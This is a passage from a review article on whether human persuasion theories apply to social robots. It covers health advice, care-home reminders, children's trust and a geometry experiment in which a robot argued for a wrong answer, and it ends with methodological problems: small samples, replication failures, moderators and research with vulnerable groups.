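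Participants did not clearly trust the robot less when it went beyond the human's advice. On a seven-point scale, their average trust in robots' advice on supplements changed by 0.10 points from before to after the conversation (95% confidence interval −0.46 to 0.66). Trust was 0.23 points lower in the group that received the extra recommendation, but the interval ran from 1.17 points lower to 0.70 higher, so a serious loss of trust cannot be ruled out.

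The 15 people who received the recommendation tended to agree that they would have taken the supplement if it had been real. This was the study's measure of compliance, but it shows only what people said they would do, since the dispenser had told everybody not to swallow anything.

The researchers also asked about prescription medicines, which the robot never discussed. Trust in robots' advice on these fell by 0.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.32). The fall was significant among people who had only received information from the robot, but not among those who also got a recommendation. The data don't support the researchers' speculation that the recommendation protected trust, because trust fell in both groups, by 0.93 and 0.53 points respectively, and the interval for the difference between the falls runs from −0.78 to +1.58. The safer reading is that a conversation about vitamins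 left people somewhat warier of robots that advise on serious illness. Acceptance also depended on the topic in an exploratory study of hospitalised children with type 1 diabetes. Over 90% accepted the idea of a robot's advice about blood glucose, but fewer accepted it for insulin doses.

Research on authority among humans would predict that the dispenser's endorsement made the robot more persuasive. The Plymouth experiment relied on this prediction but did not test it, because every participant heard the endorsement.

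### Reminders in long-term care

A reminder is a special kind of persuasion because someone who has forgotten a pill usually wants to take it, so the robot only has to bring it to mind. Reciprocity, social proof and the other principles of influence matter more for people who remember the pill but don't want to take it.

In *The role of psychological comfort with service robot reminders*, Merx, Steins and Odekerken (2025) took James, a robot with a tablet for a face, into a long-term care home in Western Europe for three days. James can remind people about medicines and appointments and suggest activities. It visited residents in their own rooms, and 45 of them, with an average age of 85, then filled in a paper questionnaire. Forty-nine staff members answered a similar one after seeing the robot at work. The team excluded residents with dementia.

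Residents who felt more at ease with the reminders accepted the robot more, those who accepted it more felt more engaged, and those who felt more engaged were more willing to make an effort to use it. The standardised strengths of these links were 0.54, 0.77 and 0.70, where 1 would normally be a perfect relationship. Their product implies that a resident one standard deviation more comfortable with reminders would be about 0.29 standard deviations more willing to make the effort. For staff, the same calculation gives about 0.69. Comfort with reminders therefore seems to predict willingness much less strongly among residents than among staff.

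Merx and colleagues describe these links as effects, but each person answered all the questions in one questionnaire after one day's contact. People who liked James in general would score high on every scale, whether or not one factor affected another. The model is based on theories of technology acceptance, which concern willingness to use a device rather than to follow its advice. The researchers did not measure whether residents acted on a reminder.

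### Six weeks with a weight-loss coach

In *Robots at Home*, one of the few long studies to record behaviour, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) divided 45 people who were trying to lose weight into three equal groups and studied them in their homes. The first group had a countertop robot called Autom. Once or twice a day it made small talk, asked how much they had eaten and exercised, and offered advice. The second group had a computer with the same software and touch screen, but without a voice, a face or moving eyes. The third group kept a paper log. The participants were 50 years old on average, and most were women.

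The experiment drew on the working alliance, psychotherapists' term for the trust and shared purpose between therapist and patient. Autom asked two of eight alliance questions each day, covering all eight every four days. From the ninth day, it compared the answers from the latest four days with those from the previous four. If the answers had worsened by more than 25 points on a 600-point scale, it switched to a "repair" mode in which it talked about the relationship.

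| | Robot | Computer | Paper log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of use | 50.6 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Average body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

People kept using the robot for significantly longer than either alternative, and they reported a closer alliance with it than with the computer. Politeness might explain some of the reported closeness, since the robot was asking people about itself, but a longer paper questionnaire at the end gave the same result.

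Weight loss was nearly the same in all three groups. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they expected everybody in such a study to lose some weight and the benefit of persistence to appear only later. They may be right, but six weeks of data can't confirm it. The robot persuaded people to keep records, which is a different behaviour from eating less.

The experiment's usage statistics cover only 33 of the 45 participants, and if the missing people were those who gave up early, all the averages are too high. The robot group's average also exceeds the planned 42 days, so part of its lead may depend on how soon the researchers collected the machines. Because the computer neither spoke nor looked at anyone, the experiment can't show whether the robot's body or its voice kept people using it. The result nevertheless fits poorly with the idea that a robot's influence comes entirely from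 novelty, since the robot group was still using the machine after six weeks.

### Trials with patients

Few robot studies since then have lasted as long. The review of 39 studies on health behaviour by Xu and colleagues includes nine with older adults, five of which had only one session. The longest had 16 sessions in two months. Six measured exercise directly, by sensor or from video. Of the two studies on medication, one ran for six weeks and used a questionnaire on adherence, and the other asked a single question about motivation, so neither measured pill-taking.

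Only two of the 39 studies involved clinical patients. In one, patients at a rehabilitation centre trained on a treadmill with a Nao over three to six months, and the researchers compared them with patients who had no robot. In the other, Pepper talked to patients once in a health clinic. That study had no comparison group, and the patients reported their own behaviour.

Medical researchers have run larger trials, although with different aims. In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon searched the literature up to April 2026 and found 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants. Fourteen trials involved older adults with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, nine involved autistic children and four involved children in hospital. More than half of the 34 trials ran for ten weeks or longer, unlike most experiments on persuasion.

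Twenty of the trials reported enough data to combine. The table shows the average effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Positive numbers mean the results were better with the robot. The prediction interval is the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. The certainty ratings follow GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to judge how much to trust a body of evidence.

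| Outcome | Trials (patients) | Effect (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 (650) | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Quality of life | 5 (472) | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 (620) | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
| Agitation | 4 (484) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
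| Stress and pain | 6 (504) | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Social and communication skills | 5 (151) | 0.45 (−0.52 to 1.42) | −1.66 to 2.56 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 (461) | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

Only the effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as the anxiety, apathy and delusions that often come with dementia, was statistically significant. When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, the effect lost significance in five of the six cases. The agitation result does not independently confirm it, because all four agitation trials are also among the six on neuropsychiatric symptoms, and three of them contributed data from the same scale to both analyses. Every prediction interval includes zero, so a care home that bought such a robot could not count on a benefit.

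None of the 34 trials had a low risk of bias, mainly because patients and staff always knew who got the robot. Some trials also compared the robot with ordinary care, so part of any benefit could have come from the extra attention of the person who brought it.

These results bear on persuasion only indirectly, because the trials measured symptoms and skills rather than whether patients did what a robot asked. Eleven of the trials used PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and doesn't speak. A patient can be calmer after stroking PARO without having been persuaded of anything. The trials are more useful for checking whether a robot's influence improves health. A robot that gets patients to exercise has achieved compliance, but the health benefit needs separate evidence, as the dieters' results suggest.

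### What makes children trust a robot

The evidence that robots influence behaviour is strongest for children, since seven-to-nine-year-olds followed robots in giving wrong answers in the line experiment (section 4). Most other work with children concerns trust. A meta-analysis of 20 studies, with participants aged 3 to 17, divided trust into two kinds. Social trust is the belief that the robot will keep its word. Researchers measure it by asking whether a child would tell the robot a secret or by counting what the child discloses. Competency trust is the belief that the robot knows what it is talking about, and it matters more for advice.

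Some of the competency studies borrowed a method from developmental psychology called the selective trust task. A child hears one speaker name familiar things correctly and another get them wrong, for example by calling a cup a ball. The two then give different names for an unfamiliar object, and the researcher asks the child which name is right. This directly tests whether a finding about human informants holds for robots. In one experiment, however, researchers found no consistent difference in trust between a reliable and an unreliable robot.

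The meta-analysis of 20 studies tested whether children trust a robot more when it looks or behaves more like a human. When the researchers analysed each kind of trust separately, they found no significant effect. When they analysed both together, more humanlike robots gained less competency trust. The researchers call the evidence tentative, and it is shaky because, in studies where the child played a game with the robot, human likeness appeared to raise competency trust in one of their statistical models and lower it in another.

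The typical study in the meta-analysis was far too small to detect the average effects reliably. These were below a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers estimated that a study of the usual size had only about an 11% chance of detecting them. An experiment would need roughly 500 children per group to reach 80% power, but the studies that compared separate groups had fewer than 40 participants on average. The effect on children's liking for robots was larger, at about half a standard deviation, but a child can like a robot without believing it. The meta-analysis also excluded autistic children and those with diabetes or cerebral palsy, who are among the children designers most often propose robots for.

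### A robot that was wrong about geometry

Researchers have studied teenagers less than young children or adults. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) tested 22 pupils (19 male, average age 16.5) from one class at a Swedish technical school. Each pupil solved a three-part geometry problem with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected from inside. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared set.

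The robot cooperated sensibly on the first two parts. In the third, pupils had to apply a theorem they had recently learned, by which one angle is twice as large as another. After a pupil proposed a solution, the robot objected that the angle was four times as large. If the pupil disagreed, the robot gave up to six arguments for its claim, some about the diagram's appearance and some about a second angle that it said belonged in the calculation. Finally, it asked the pupil to choose between the two solutions.

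Of the 22 pupils, three accepted the wrong answer at once, eleven accepted it after the debate and eight never accepted it. In total, 64% accepted it (95% confidence interval about 43% to 80%). All 22 had shown during the session that they knew how to get the right answer, 21 of them before the robot objected.

The researchers tried to make this a test of the robot's arguments, so they presented it as a peer, gave it a neutral voice and kept it from mentioning other pupils' answers or claiming expertise. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, they were trying to block the peripheral route to persuasion. They could not block it entirely, because pupils may expect a robot to be good at mathematics. The robot had also just been right twice, which gave pupils a good reason to take its objection seriously.

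Pupils who resisted had rated their own mathematical ability higher beforehand than those who gave in after the debate (0.72 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also reported using AI chatbots much less (0.13 against 0.73). These are correlations among 19 pupils, and González-Oliveras and colleagues treat them as hypotheses for later work. Pupils who find mathematics hard might both use chatbots more and defer to the robot more, without the chatbots causing the deference.

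To describe how resistance develops, the team scored each pupil's replies to the robot's first two challenges. A reasoned criticism counted 1, a flat denial or a request for reasons 0.67, a non-committal answer 0.33 and agreement 0. They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to replies to stronger challenges. One pupil who asked why the robot thought so (0.67, challenge strength 0.77) and then agreed with it (0, challenge strength 1) scored 0.29. Pupils who held out to the end averaged 0.65, and those who eventually gave in averaged 0.29. The score doesn't predict the outcome in any strong sense, because it describes the start of the same argument. But the results suggest that people who answer with reasons are harder to persuade than people who only say no.

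The pupils' trust ratings diverged only after the debate. Before the session, those who later resisted and those who later gave in after the debate trusted the robot's mathematics equally (0.75 on average in both groups). Straight afterwards, trust had risen among those who gave in and fallen among those who resisted. About ten minutes later the gap had mostly closed, although nobody had yet told the pupils that the robot was wrong. The last question was worded slightly differently, so this change may not be real, but it is consistent with some pupils having agreed just to end the argument, without believing the robot. The pupils also knew that they were helping to test whether the robot could solve problems collaboratively, which may have made agreeing seem cooperative.

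No human made the same false claim, so the experiment can't show whether pupils defer to a robot more or less than to a classmate.

### Which theories researchers have tested in these groups

A fair test would compare the same robot with and without the technique (section 1), in the group of interest, and record what people do. Researchers have tested very little this way with older adults or patients. In the review by Xu and colleagues, all seven exercise studies with older adults had the robot give instructions, six had it demonstrate movements and five had it praise people. These coaching methods may work well, but studies that use them provide little evidence about authority, social proof or consistency.

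| Idea from human persuasion | Older adults and patients | Children and teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Assumed: every Plymouth participant heard that the robot was an adviser | One exercise study with teenagers cited scientific evidence |
| Conformity and social proof | No test | Children followed a group of robots |
| Reciprocity | Two exercise studies had the robot ask people to teach it in return | No test |
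| Commitment and consistency | No test | No test |
| Politeness | Retirement-home residents' ratings only | No test |
| Working alliance | Dieters kept records for longer with a robot | No test |
| Argument | No test | Most pupils accepted a wrong answer, with no human or silent robot for comparison |

The review's entry on reciprocity records only that the robots in those two studies used the strategy, not that anyone compared them with a robot that asked for nothing in return. The effect of empathy is also hard to isolate, because in two studies with older adults the robot showed concern or reassured people but also gave instructions and praise. As for commitment, children in one experiment promised, both before and after talking with a robot, to eat a certain number of portions of fruit. The researchers used the promise to measure the robot's influence, although research on human consistency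 suggests that making a promise is itself a means of influence.

None of these studies measured reactance, so it is not in the table. The nearest evidence is that retirement-home residents rated a command as the least polite wording. It is still unknown whether a frail person who depends on a care home would defy a bossy robot or quietly do as it said.

Researchers who apply findings from students to these groups also assume that persuasion works the same way in them, and the human theories give reasons to doubt this. In the elaboration likelihood model, superficial cues matter more to people who can't weigh an argument. A robot's friendly voice or official introduction should therefore influence someone with mild dementia more than it influences a student, and the quality of its reasons should matter less. The geometry experiment offers a rough hint of this, since pupils who felt less sure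 of their mathematics gave way more often to bad arguments. Nobody has yet tested this directly by having a robot give strong and weak reasons for the same advice to people who differ in how well they can weigh them.

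## Why experiments on the same theory disagree

Two experiments on the same theory can disagree because the effect really is stronger in one situation than in the other. Researchers call a factor that changes the strength of an effect, such as the participants' age, a moderator. Researchers may also have tested different questions under the same name, or their results may differ only because of chance or how they analysed the data. A larger sample can resolve a disagreement caused by chance, but not one caused by testing different questions.

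### Turning an abstract trait into a robot

Persuasion theories describe abstract traits such as credibility, and each team has to decide how its robot will show them. The concrete version of a trait is called its factor expression. Among the experiments that Liu and colleagues reviewed, different experiments expressed credibility through a title, a trustworthy face, a metaphor or a cited expert. Two experiments both studied "social speech", but one compared a robot that spoke with one that did not, while the other compared emotional with emotionless speech.

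One experiment might find that giving a robot a title does not persuade people, while another finds that giving a robot a trustworthy face does. These results conflict only if people found both robots credible, which the experimenters may not have checked. The robots' bodies also vary across studies. The 39 studies on health behaviour that Xu and colleagues reviewed used 22 different robots, 18 of which appeared in only one study.

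Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers first test whether people perceive the intended trait. They point to the study of polite advice for a retirement home (section 8), which compared eight ways of wording the same advice, as a model. Before a team spends months measuring a "polite" robot's influence, such a test can show that no one finds the robot polite. Later teams can also reuse an expression that passes the test.

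The wrist-turning experiment (section 5) shows both the value of the remedy and its limits. Participants already saw Pepper as an expert before it spoke, so a pilot test would have shown the researchers that a claim of expertise could have little effect. But the goodwill conversation got people to exercise much more without raising their ratings of the robot's goodwill, so a team that followed the recommendation strictly might have dropped the version that worked.

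An unreliable questionnaire weakens the test of a theory, and the scale used to measure Pepper's goodwill was unreliable. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, reviewed nine meta-analyses of human-robot interaction and found that this problem is widespread. One of the meta-analyses reported that some researchers had devised their own measures without reporting their validity or reliability.

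### Ratings and behaviour

People's opinions of a robot often don't match their behaviour towards it. In one experiment, people followed a robot more when it moved and gestured, but did not rate it as more persuasive (section 6). Sometimes this happens because attitudes and compliance are different things (section 1).

Measurement error can also hide a real correlation. Suppose that liking a robot and being willing to comply with it truly correlate at 0.4, but a team measures liking with a short questionnaire and compliance with a single decision, and half the variation in each measure is noise. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 190 people, more than nearly all persuasion experiments with physical robots have had. Finding no correlation between ratings and compliance is therefore weak evidence that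 people's opinions of a robot don't affect whether they comply.

### Compared with what?

How effective a robot appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. The best measurements of this come from research on learning. *Social robots* (De Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026) combined 78 studies, with 4,819 participants, in which a physical robot taught cognitive skills such as vocabulary. The table shows how many standard deviations higher people scored on a later test with the robot's teaching than without it.

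| What the researchers compared the robot with | Average effect | Spread between studies (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A sham task, such as playing with the robot without the lesson | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| A tablet, laptop or other virtual interface | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| A human teacher, when the robot assisted a teacher | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| A human teacher, when the robot replaced the teacher | −0.06 | 0.40 |

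Taken alone, the first row suggests that robots teach well and the last that they add nothing, and both conclusions could be right. Comparing a lesson with no training shows only that a lesson is better than no lesson, and the published test statistics imply that just eight comparisons were of this type.

The two rows on human teachers also cover different questions. One is whether a class benefits from having a robot as well as a teacher, and the other is whether a robot can do the teacher's job. De Winter and colleagues suggest that a robot can lead drills while the teacher answers unexpected questions and deals with breakdowns. Pupils may also have benefited from the extra attention. The robot's role was not randomly assigned in the original studies, so other differences between them could contribute to the disagreement.

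The last column helps to separate chance from real differences. With two equal groups, chance alone spreads study results by about 2/√N standard deviations, where N is the total number of participants. That is 0.25 for the average study, which had 62 participants, and 0.37 for a study with 30. The 45 comparisons with human teachers had an overall spread of 0.70, far more than chance would produce, and the robot's role explains much of it. But the spread in the comparisons with virtual interfaces, 0.37, is about what chance would produce if most of those studies were small. Disagreement over whether a robot teaches better than a tablet may therefore be largely due to chance.

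Although learning differs from persuasion, the early persuasion experiments show a similar pattern. Robots generally did better than pamphlets and phones but had mixed results against virtual agents and people (section 1). Many other persuasion experiments compared robots only with each other, so they don't show how much any of the robots influenced people.

Comparisons with humans are also difficult because a robot may persuade less just by doing its job worse. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) pooled 146 studies that avoided this problem by matching artificial and human partners on performance. Experiments on robot persuasion rarely match the two so closely. In the first file-renaming experiment (section 2), for example, the robot also differed from the human experimenter in size and voice.

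### One session with a hidden operator

Of the studies Liu and colleagues reviewed, 87% took place in laboratories and 64% used artificial tasks, often with a hidden operator (section 1). Only 12% were in the field, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together accounted for 61% of all the studies.

Researchers use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly controls the robot, because robots often misunderstand people, especially young children and non-native speakers. But the operator understands what participants say and can judge when to speak, so the experiment measures the influence of a robot guided by human judgement. An autonomous robot may do worse with the same technique because it interrupts people or answers the wrong question. Operators who know the hypothesis might also unintentionally time the robot's lines better in one condition than in another.

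Short sessions are vulnerable to the novelty effect, a response to the robot's newness that fades with repeated contact. Novelty can increase compliance, because people are curious, or reduce it, because they watch the robot instead of listening. The evidence on how much it matters is mixed. People who returned to the robot Misty after a week walked about for less time than on their first visit (section 7), but dieters kept using Autom for over six weeks (section 8). De Winter and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which training that lasted one to four weeks produced larger effects than shorter training. If novelty were the only factor, longer training would produce smaller effects, but it also gives people more practice.

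Liu and colleagues recommend repeated sessions, or a first meeting in which participants get used to the robot before the experiment begins. Neither would remove the novelty of robots in general, which wears off more slowly. Leichtmann and colleagues point out that many participants had seen robots only in science-fiction films. If robots become common at work and at home, today's findings may not hold for people who grow up with them.

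Volunteers may also behave differently because they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). This may be another reason messages about water that worked on volunteers were less reliable in public (section 5).

### Ten identical experiments

Small experiments will often disagree even when they use the same robot, task and measure. Suppose a technique has a true effect of d = 0.3, meaning that it raises the average score by 0.3 standard deviations, and ten teams each test it with 25 people per group.

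The standard error of the difference between two such groups is √(2/25), or about 0.28. To reach p < .05, a team must observe a difference of at least 2.01 standard errors, or 0.57. That is nearly twice the true effect, and chance produces a difference that large only about 18% of the time. On average, then, about two of the ten teams will report that the technique works and eight will report no significant effect. There is a 14% chance that none of the ten will find a significant effect.

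A reader who counts successes and failures would call this evidence mixed, although all ten teams studied the same effect. The successful teams would also overestimate its size, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Their estimates would all be at least 0.57 and would average about 0.72, roughly 2.4 times the true value. Pooling all ten experiments would solve the problem, because a sample of 500 people gives a better than 90% chance of detecting the effect.

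The curse also affects replications. A team that relied on the published figure of 0.72 would calculate that it needed about 32 people per group for 80% power. Its actual power would be about 22%, so the replication would fail nearly four times out of five even though the technique works.

Real experiments on robots are often smaller than these. Four of the meta-analyses that Leichtmann and colleagues examined reported median total sample sizes, which ranged from 21 to 37 people. In another, on cognitive training, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. Effects were mostly small to moderate. Some of these studies put every participant through every condition, which requires fewer people, but Leichtmann and colleagues still conclude that many are underpowered.

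Few teams seem to plan for statistical power. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (*Have I Got the Power?*, 2022) reviewed 68 experimental papers from two robotics conferences held in 2019 and 2020. Only five reported a power analysis, and two of those analyses were done after the experiment. One of the other three papers gave a required sample of up to 250 people, but only 49 were recruited.

### Choosing what to analyse and what to publish

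Researchers make many decisions after they have seen their data, such as whom to exclude and which outcome to emphasise, and a single decision can change the result. In the door-in-the-face experiment in Goslar, the technique backfired significantly only if the researchers excluded people who had accepted the extreme request (section 3). Each additional outcome that researchers test also adds another chance of a false positive (section 6).

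Selective publication then keeps many of the failures out of the literature. If journals had accepted only the significant results from the ten imaginary teams, the published results would look consistent but give the wrong effect size. One meta-analysis of personality in human-robot interaction, included in the review by Leichtmann and colleagues, found statistical signs of this bias.

De Winter and colleagues looked for bias in how researchers describe their results. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each of the 146 papers they studied five times and rate how favourably the paper described the robot. Papers with larger effects had a more positive tone (r = 0.47), but better results justify more praise, so this correlation alone doesn't show bias. Mismatches between tone and results are stronger evidence of bias. In one Japanese experiment, the researchers wrote that the robot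 was as effective as a human teacher, although pupils taught by the robot did 0.85 standard deviations worse.

Studies from Europe had a less positive tone and smaller effects, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.53 elsewhere. The gap in effects remained after the researchers accounted for the type of control group. But the "human teacher" control category includes both studies where robots assisted a teacher and studies where robots replaced one. If robots assisted teachers more often outside Europe, that could explain part of the gap, even with equally honest reporting everywhere.

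### Human findings that may not hold

A robot experiment can also find no effect because the human finding it borrows is weak. In a project published in 2015, psychologists repeated 100 published experiments and judged that only 39 had replicated. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, ran into this problem when they set out to test whether the silent presence of a Nao or Pepper robot changes how well people perform a task. Psychologists call this effect social facilitation and have studied it since 1898. Unlike many robot researchers, the team first checked whether a human observer had the effect.

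In the team's first attempt, 25 people worked alone and 20 with an observer in the room. Participants matched coloured shapes on a tablet and then answered questions about a story. The observer made no significant difference to their speed, accuracy or memory. For the second attempt, with 31 new participants, the team offered £0.20 for each correct sum and moved the observer to the participant's table. A supposed software fault displayed each answer in advance, so people could cheat. The team estimated that participants cheated on 24% of the sums with an observer and 22% without one. The team then abandoned its plan to test the robots.

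If Irfan and colleagues had started with robots, they might have concluded that people respond to human observers but not to robots. But their result is not strong evidence against social facilitation between people. The average effect in earlier meta-analyses was around 0.2 standard deviations or less, and the first experiment had only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Participants in the second experiment also felt more observed when alone than with the observer, so working alone may not have been a true baseline.

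In older studies, participants working "alone" were also often not alone. In a 1983 meta-analysis of 241 studies, the experimenter was in the same room in 96 reports, and only 100 reports stated that the experimenter was in a different room.

Robot researchers have also borrowed cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. One of its standard demonstrations is induced compliance, in which people who agree to argue against their own opinion then move towards the position they defended. *When replication fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses the largest attempt to repeat this across many laboratories, which did not reproduce the finding. Dissonance is related to, but distinct from, the consistency principle behind foot-in-the-door, so the failure is a reason to recheck that technique with people rather than to abandon it.

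Other human findings have replicated better. Door-in-the-face worked again in Cologne, and most people still obeyed the professor in the shortened shock experiment in Poland. When one of these techniques fails with a robot, the failure is therefore stronger evidence about robots than when the technique relies on an effect that psychologists can't reliably produce with human persuaders.

### Repeating the robot experiments

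Direct evidence on replication in human-robot interaction is scarce. *Crisis Ahead?* describes three attempts that did not reproduce the original results. In the most thorough, Daniel Ullman and colleagues repeated their own study, which had 42 participants, because they doubted its results. They tested 140 people with a different robot, 200 with the same robot and 396 online. Most of the original results did not recur, and they concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

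In the second attempt, 107 people showed no significant tendency to give a humanoid robot answers meant to please it, although earlier research had found this tendency with computers. The third attempt, which used a virtual-reality copy of the original robot, had only 38 participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Megan Strait and colleagues had more success with a project in Germany, the United States and Mexico. They tested the joint Simon effect, in which sharing a simple reaction task with a partner changes how quickly people respond, as if they were also doing the partner's part. One hypothesis held up, but the team could not properly test a second because two of the three sites lost data.

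Later results have been more encouraging, though none concern whether people do what a robot asks. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban and colleagues (2025) had people who care for relatives or friends talk online with a social robot ten times in five weeks. They reported that the results matched those of their earlier study with a different group. FORRT's *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, a database of replications, records this as a success, but the same team ran both studies.

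*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of an experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style again improved people's attitude to the brand, but effects were generally smaller than in the original, which suggests that other replications may also find smaller effects. The winner's curse, the tendency of statistically significant results to overstate the true effect, could explain the drop. So could familiarity, since people know chatbots much better now than they did at the time of the original study.

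The potential size of the problem in robotics is "yet unknown", according to the page for the 2024 IEEE RO-MAN workshop *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*.

### What methodologists propose

The most direct remedy is larger samples. Detecting an effect of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 175 people per group. Leichtmann and colleagues also mention a proposal to lower the significance threshold from .05 to .005, which would raise the number to about 300 per group. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* repeated a study of whether people think a mistreated robot feels pain. To plan for a realistic effect, the team took the smallest one in the original study, 0.38, and calculated that they needed 294 participants for 90% power. They also registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which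 stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

Studies would need fewer participants if each person met both versions of a robot. If a person's two responses correlate at 0.5, about 90 people would be enough instead of 350. This design suits ratings better than requests, because someone who has just refused a robot's request will interpret the next one differently.

Some robot researchers object that samples of this size tie up robots, rooms and assistants for long periods. They see a more basic problem in how much results change with the participants, the task or the way researchers introduce the robot, so that a large experiment might only establish precisely what happens in one narrow situation. The objection is reasonable for questions about moderators but weaker for comparing results between laboratories, because nobody can tell whether a change of task mattered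 when both results are mostly noise.

Irfan and colleagues add that researchers should reproduce a human effect with people before trying it with robots, publish null results and develop their own reference tasks instead of relying on old ones from psychology. Better reporting would also help others repeat studies. Esterwood, Andriella and Pridham propose a standard appendix form for details that authors often leave out. *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (2025) reports that nine experts who reviewed such a form thought it valuable and asked for more detail on qualitative research.

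The most ambitious plan is Many Robots, in which several laboratories would repeat important experiments with real robots and broad samples of people. According to IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), the organisers were still deciding which experiments to repeat. They want the community to choose experiments for their theoretical or practical value, because critics of similar projects in other fields complained that organisers had picked famous or easy-to-run studies.

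### Real moderators and convenient ones

Some disagreements probably reflect real moderators, such as the task. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* mentions experiments in which a playful tone and a factual tone persuaded people about equally. But Jennifer Goetz and colleagues found that people complied more when the robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. If a playful robot is more persuasive in a game and less persuasive in an exercise session, an experiment that doesn't separate the two tasks could find no difference overall.

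Researchers can also easily invent a moderator after the fact. Sasaki and Inaba suggest that social relationships, the quality of the interaction and the experimental set-up explain why people conformed to robots in a card game but not in the earlier line-judging experiment. They may be right, but the two experiments differed in dozens of ways, any of which could explain the difference in results. Leichtmann and colleagues warn that if researchers can always explain a failure by some hidden difference, no result can count against the theory. A moderator is well supported when one experiment varies both the moderator and the persuasion technique, with enough participants to detect a change in the technique's effect.

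By that standard, few of the moderators proposed for robot persuasion are established. The table sorts the main conflicts by their most likely explanation and gives the main reason to doubt each explanation.

| Likeliest explanation | Conflict | Probable cause | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real moderator | Robots improve on human teaching in some studies but not in others | Whether the robot assists the teacher or replaces them | The studies differed in other ways too |
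| Real moderator | People follow robot peers in a card game, but adults resist them on easy lines | How unsure people are, and whether they expect robots to know better | In the one experiment with both clear and ambiguous items, robots had no significant influence on either |
| Real moderator | A robot's tone affects compliance in one experiment but not in others | Whether the tone suits the task | Little direct evidence |
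| Different questions | People obey robots in charge, but a robot without authority persuades better | Obeying orders is different from accepting advice | Nobody has varied a robot's authority in the file-renaming task |
| Different questions | Goodwill increases exercise but not ratings | Behaviour and opinion are separate outcomes | The goodwill scale was unreliable |
| Different questions | Social cues reduce reactance in one experiment and increase it in others | Replacing text with a robot is different from making a robot more expressive | Forceful wording may also matter |
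| Different questions | Messages about water work in the laboratory but not reliably in public | Volunteers and passers-by have different reasons to listen | The public studies with SMOOTH had no comparison group |
| Chance or analysis | People obey a human more than a robot when renaming files, but equally in the shock experiment | Groups of 20, with nearly everyone obeying | The tasks differ as well |
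| Chance or analysis | Door-in-the-face with a robot either backfires or has no clear effect | The exclusion of people who accepted the extreme request | An unusually high share of the control group said yes |
| Chance or analysis | A robot's gender matters in some experiments but not in others | Small groups and many tests | Female robots received more donations in both donation experiments |
| Undecided | A short robot gets more help than a tall one, the reverse of the human pattern | Chance, or the robot's height relative to a seated person's eyes | The result was at the edge of significance (p = .052) |

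## Added difficulties of research with vulnerable people

A vulnerable population is a group of people whose age, illness, disability or dependence makes them easier to influence or harm, or less able to refuse. According to the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, vulnerability can be fixed or depend on the situation. For example, someone may be much easier to persuade in hospital the night after an operation than at home.

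Mistakes about whether persuasion theories transfer to robots do more harm when the people involved are vulnerable. If an experiment wrongly suggests that a robot gets students to drink more water, little harm results. If a care home relies on the same result and has staff offer water less often, residents may become dehydrated. The opposite mistake is also harmful, because designers who think a robot has no influence won't guard against the influence it has. Both mistakes are more likely with vulnerable people, because the usual research methods work less well with them.

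### Students in place of patients

Researchers often recruit people who are nearby. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), an experiment on conformity to robots, had 17 participants, all students or researchers at Ghent University, with an average age of 28. They worked in the building where the experiment took place, and the experimenters invited them in person. In Xu and colleagues' review of robots for health behaviour, 19 of the 39 studies tested general adults or students, more than the number that tested older adults, children, adolescents and clinical patients combined.

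Testing stand-ins can produce a false positive, an effect that does not exist in the intended group. In the study of polite advice (section 8), younger adults found some wordings clearly more persuasive than others, but retirement-home residents did not. Hammer and colleagues concluded that a robot for older people should avoid hints such as "Did you think about drinking some water?" because the younger adults had rated them badly, although the residents had rated them as persuasive as any other wording and among the most polite. Ten residents are too few to show that the hints work, but they are a better guide to what residents like than 20 younger adults.

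Testing stand-ins can also produce a false negative. In the line-judging experiment, adults resisted the robots, but children gave more wrong answers when the robots answered incorrectly (section 4). A team that tested only adults might have concluded that the same robots would be harmless in a classroom.

### Answers people can't give or don't mean

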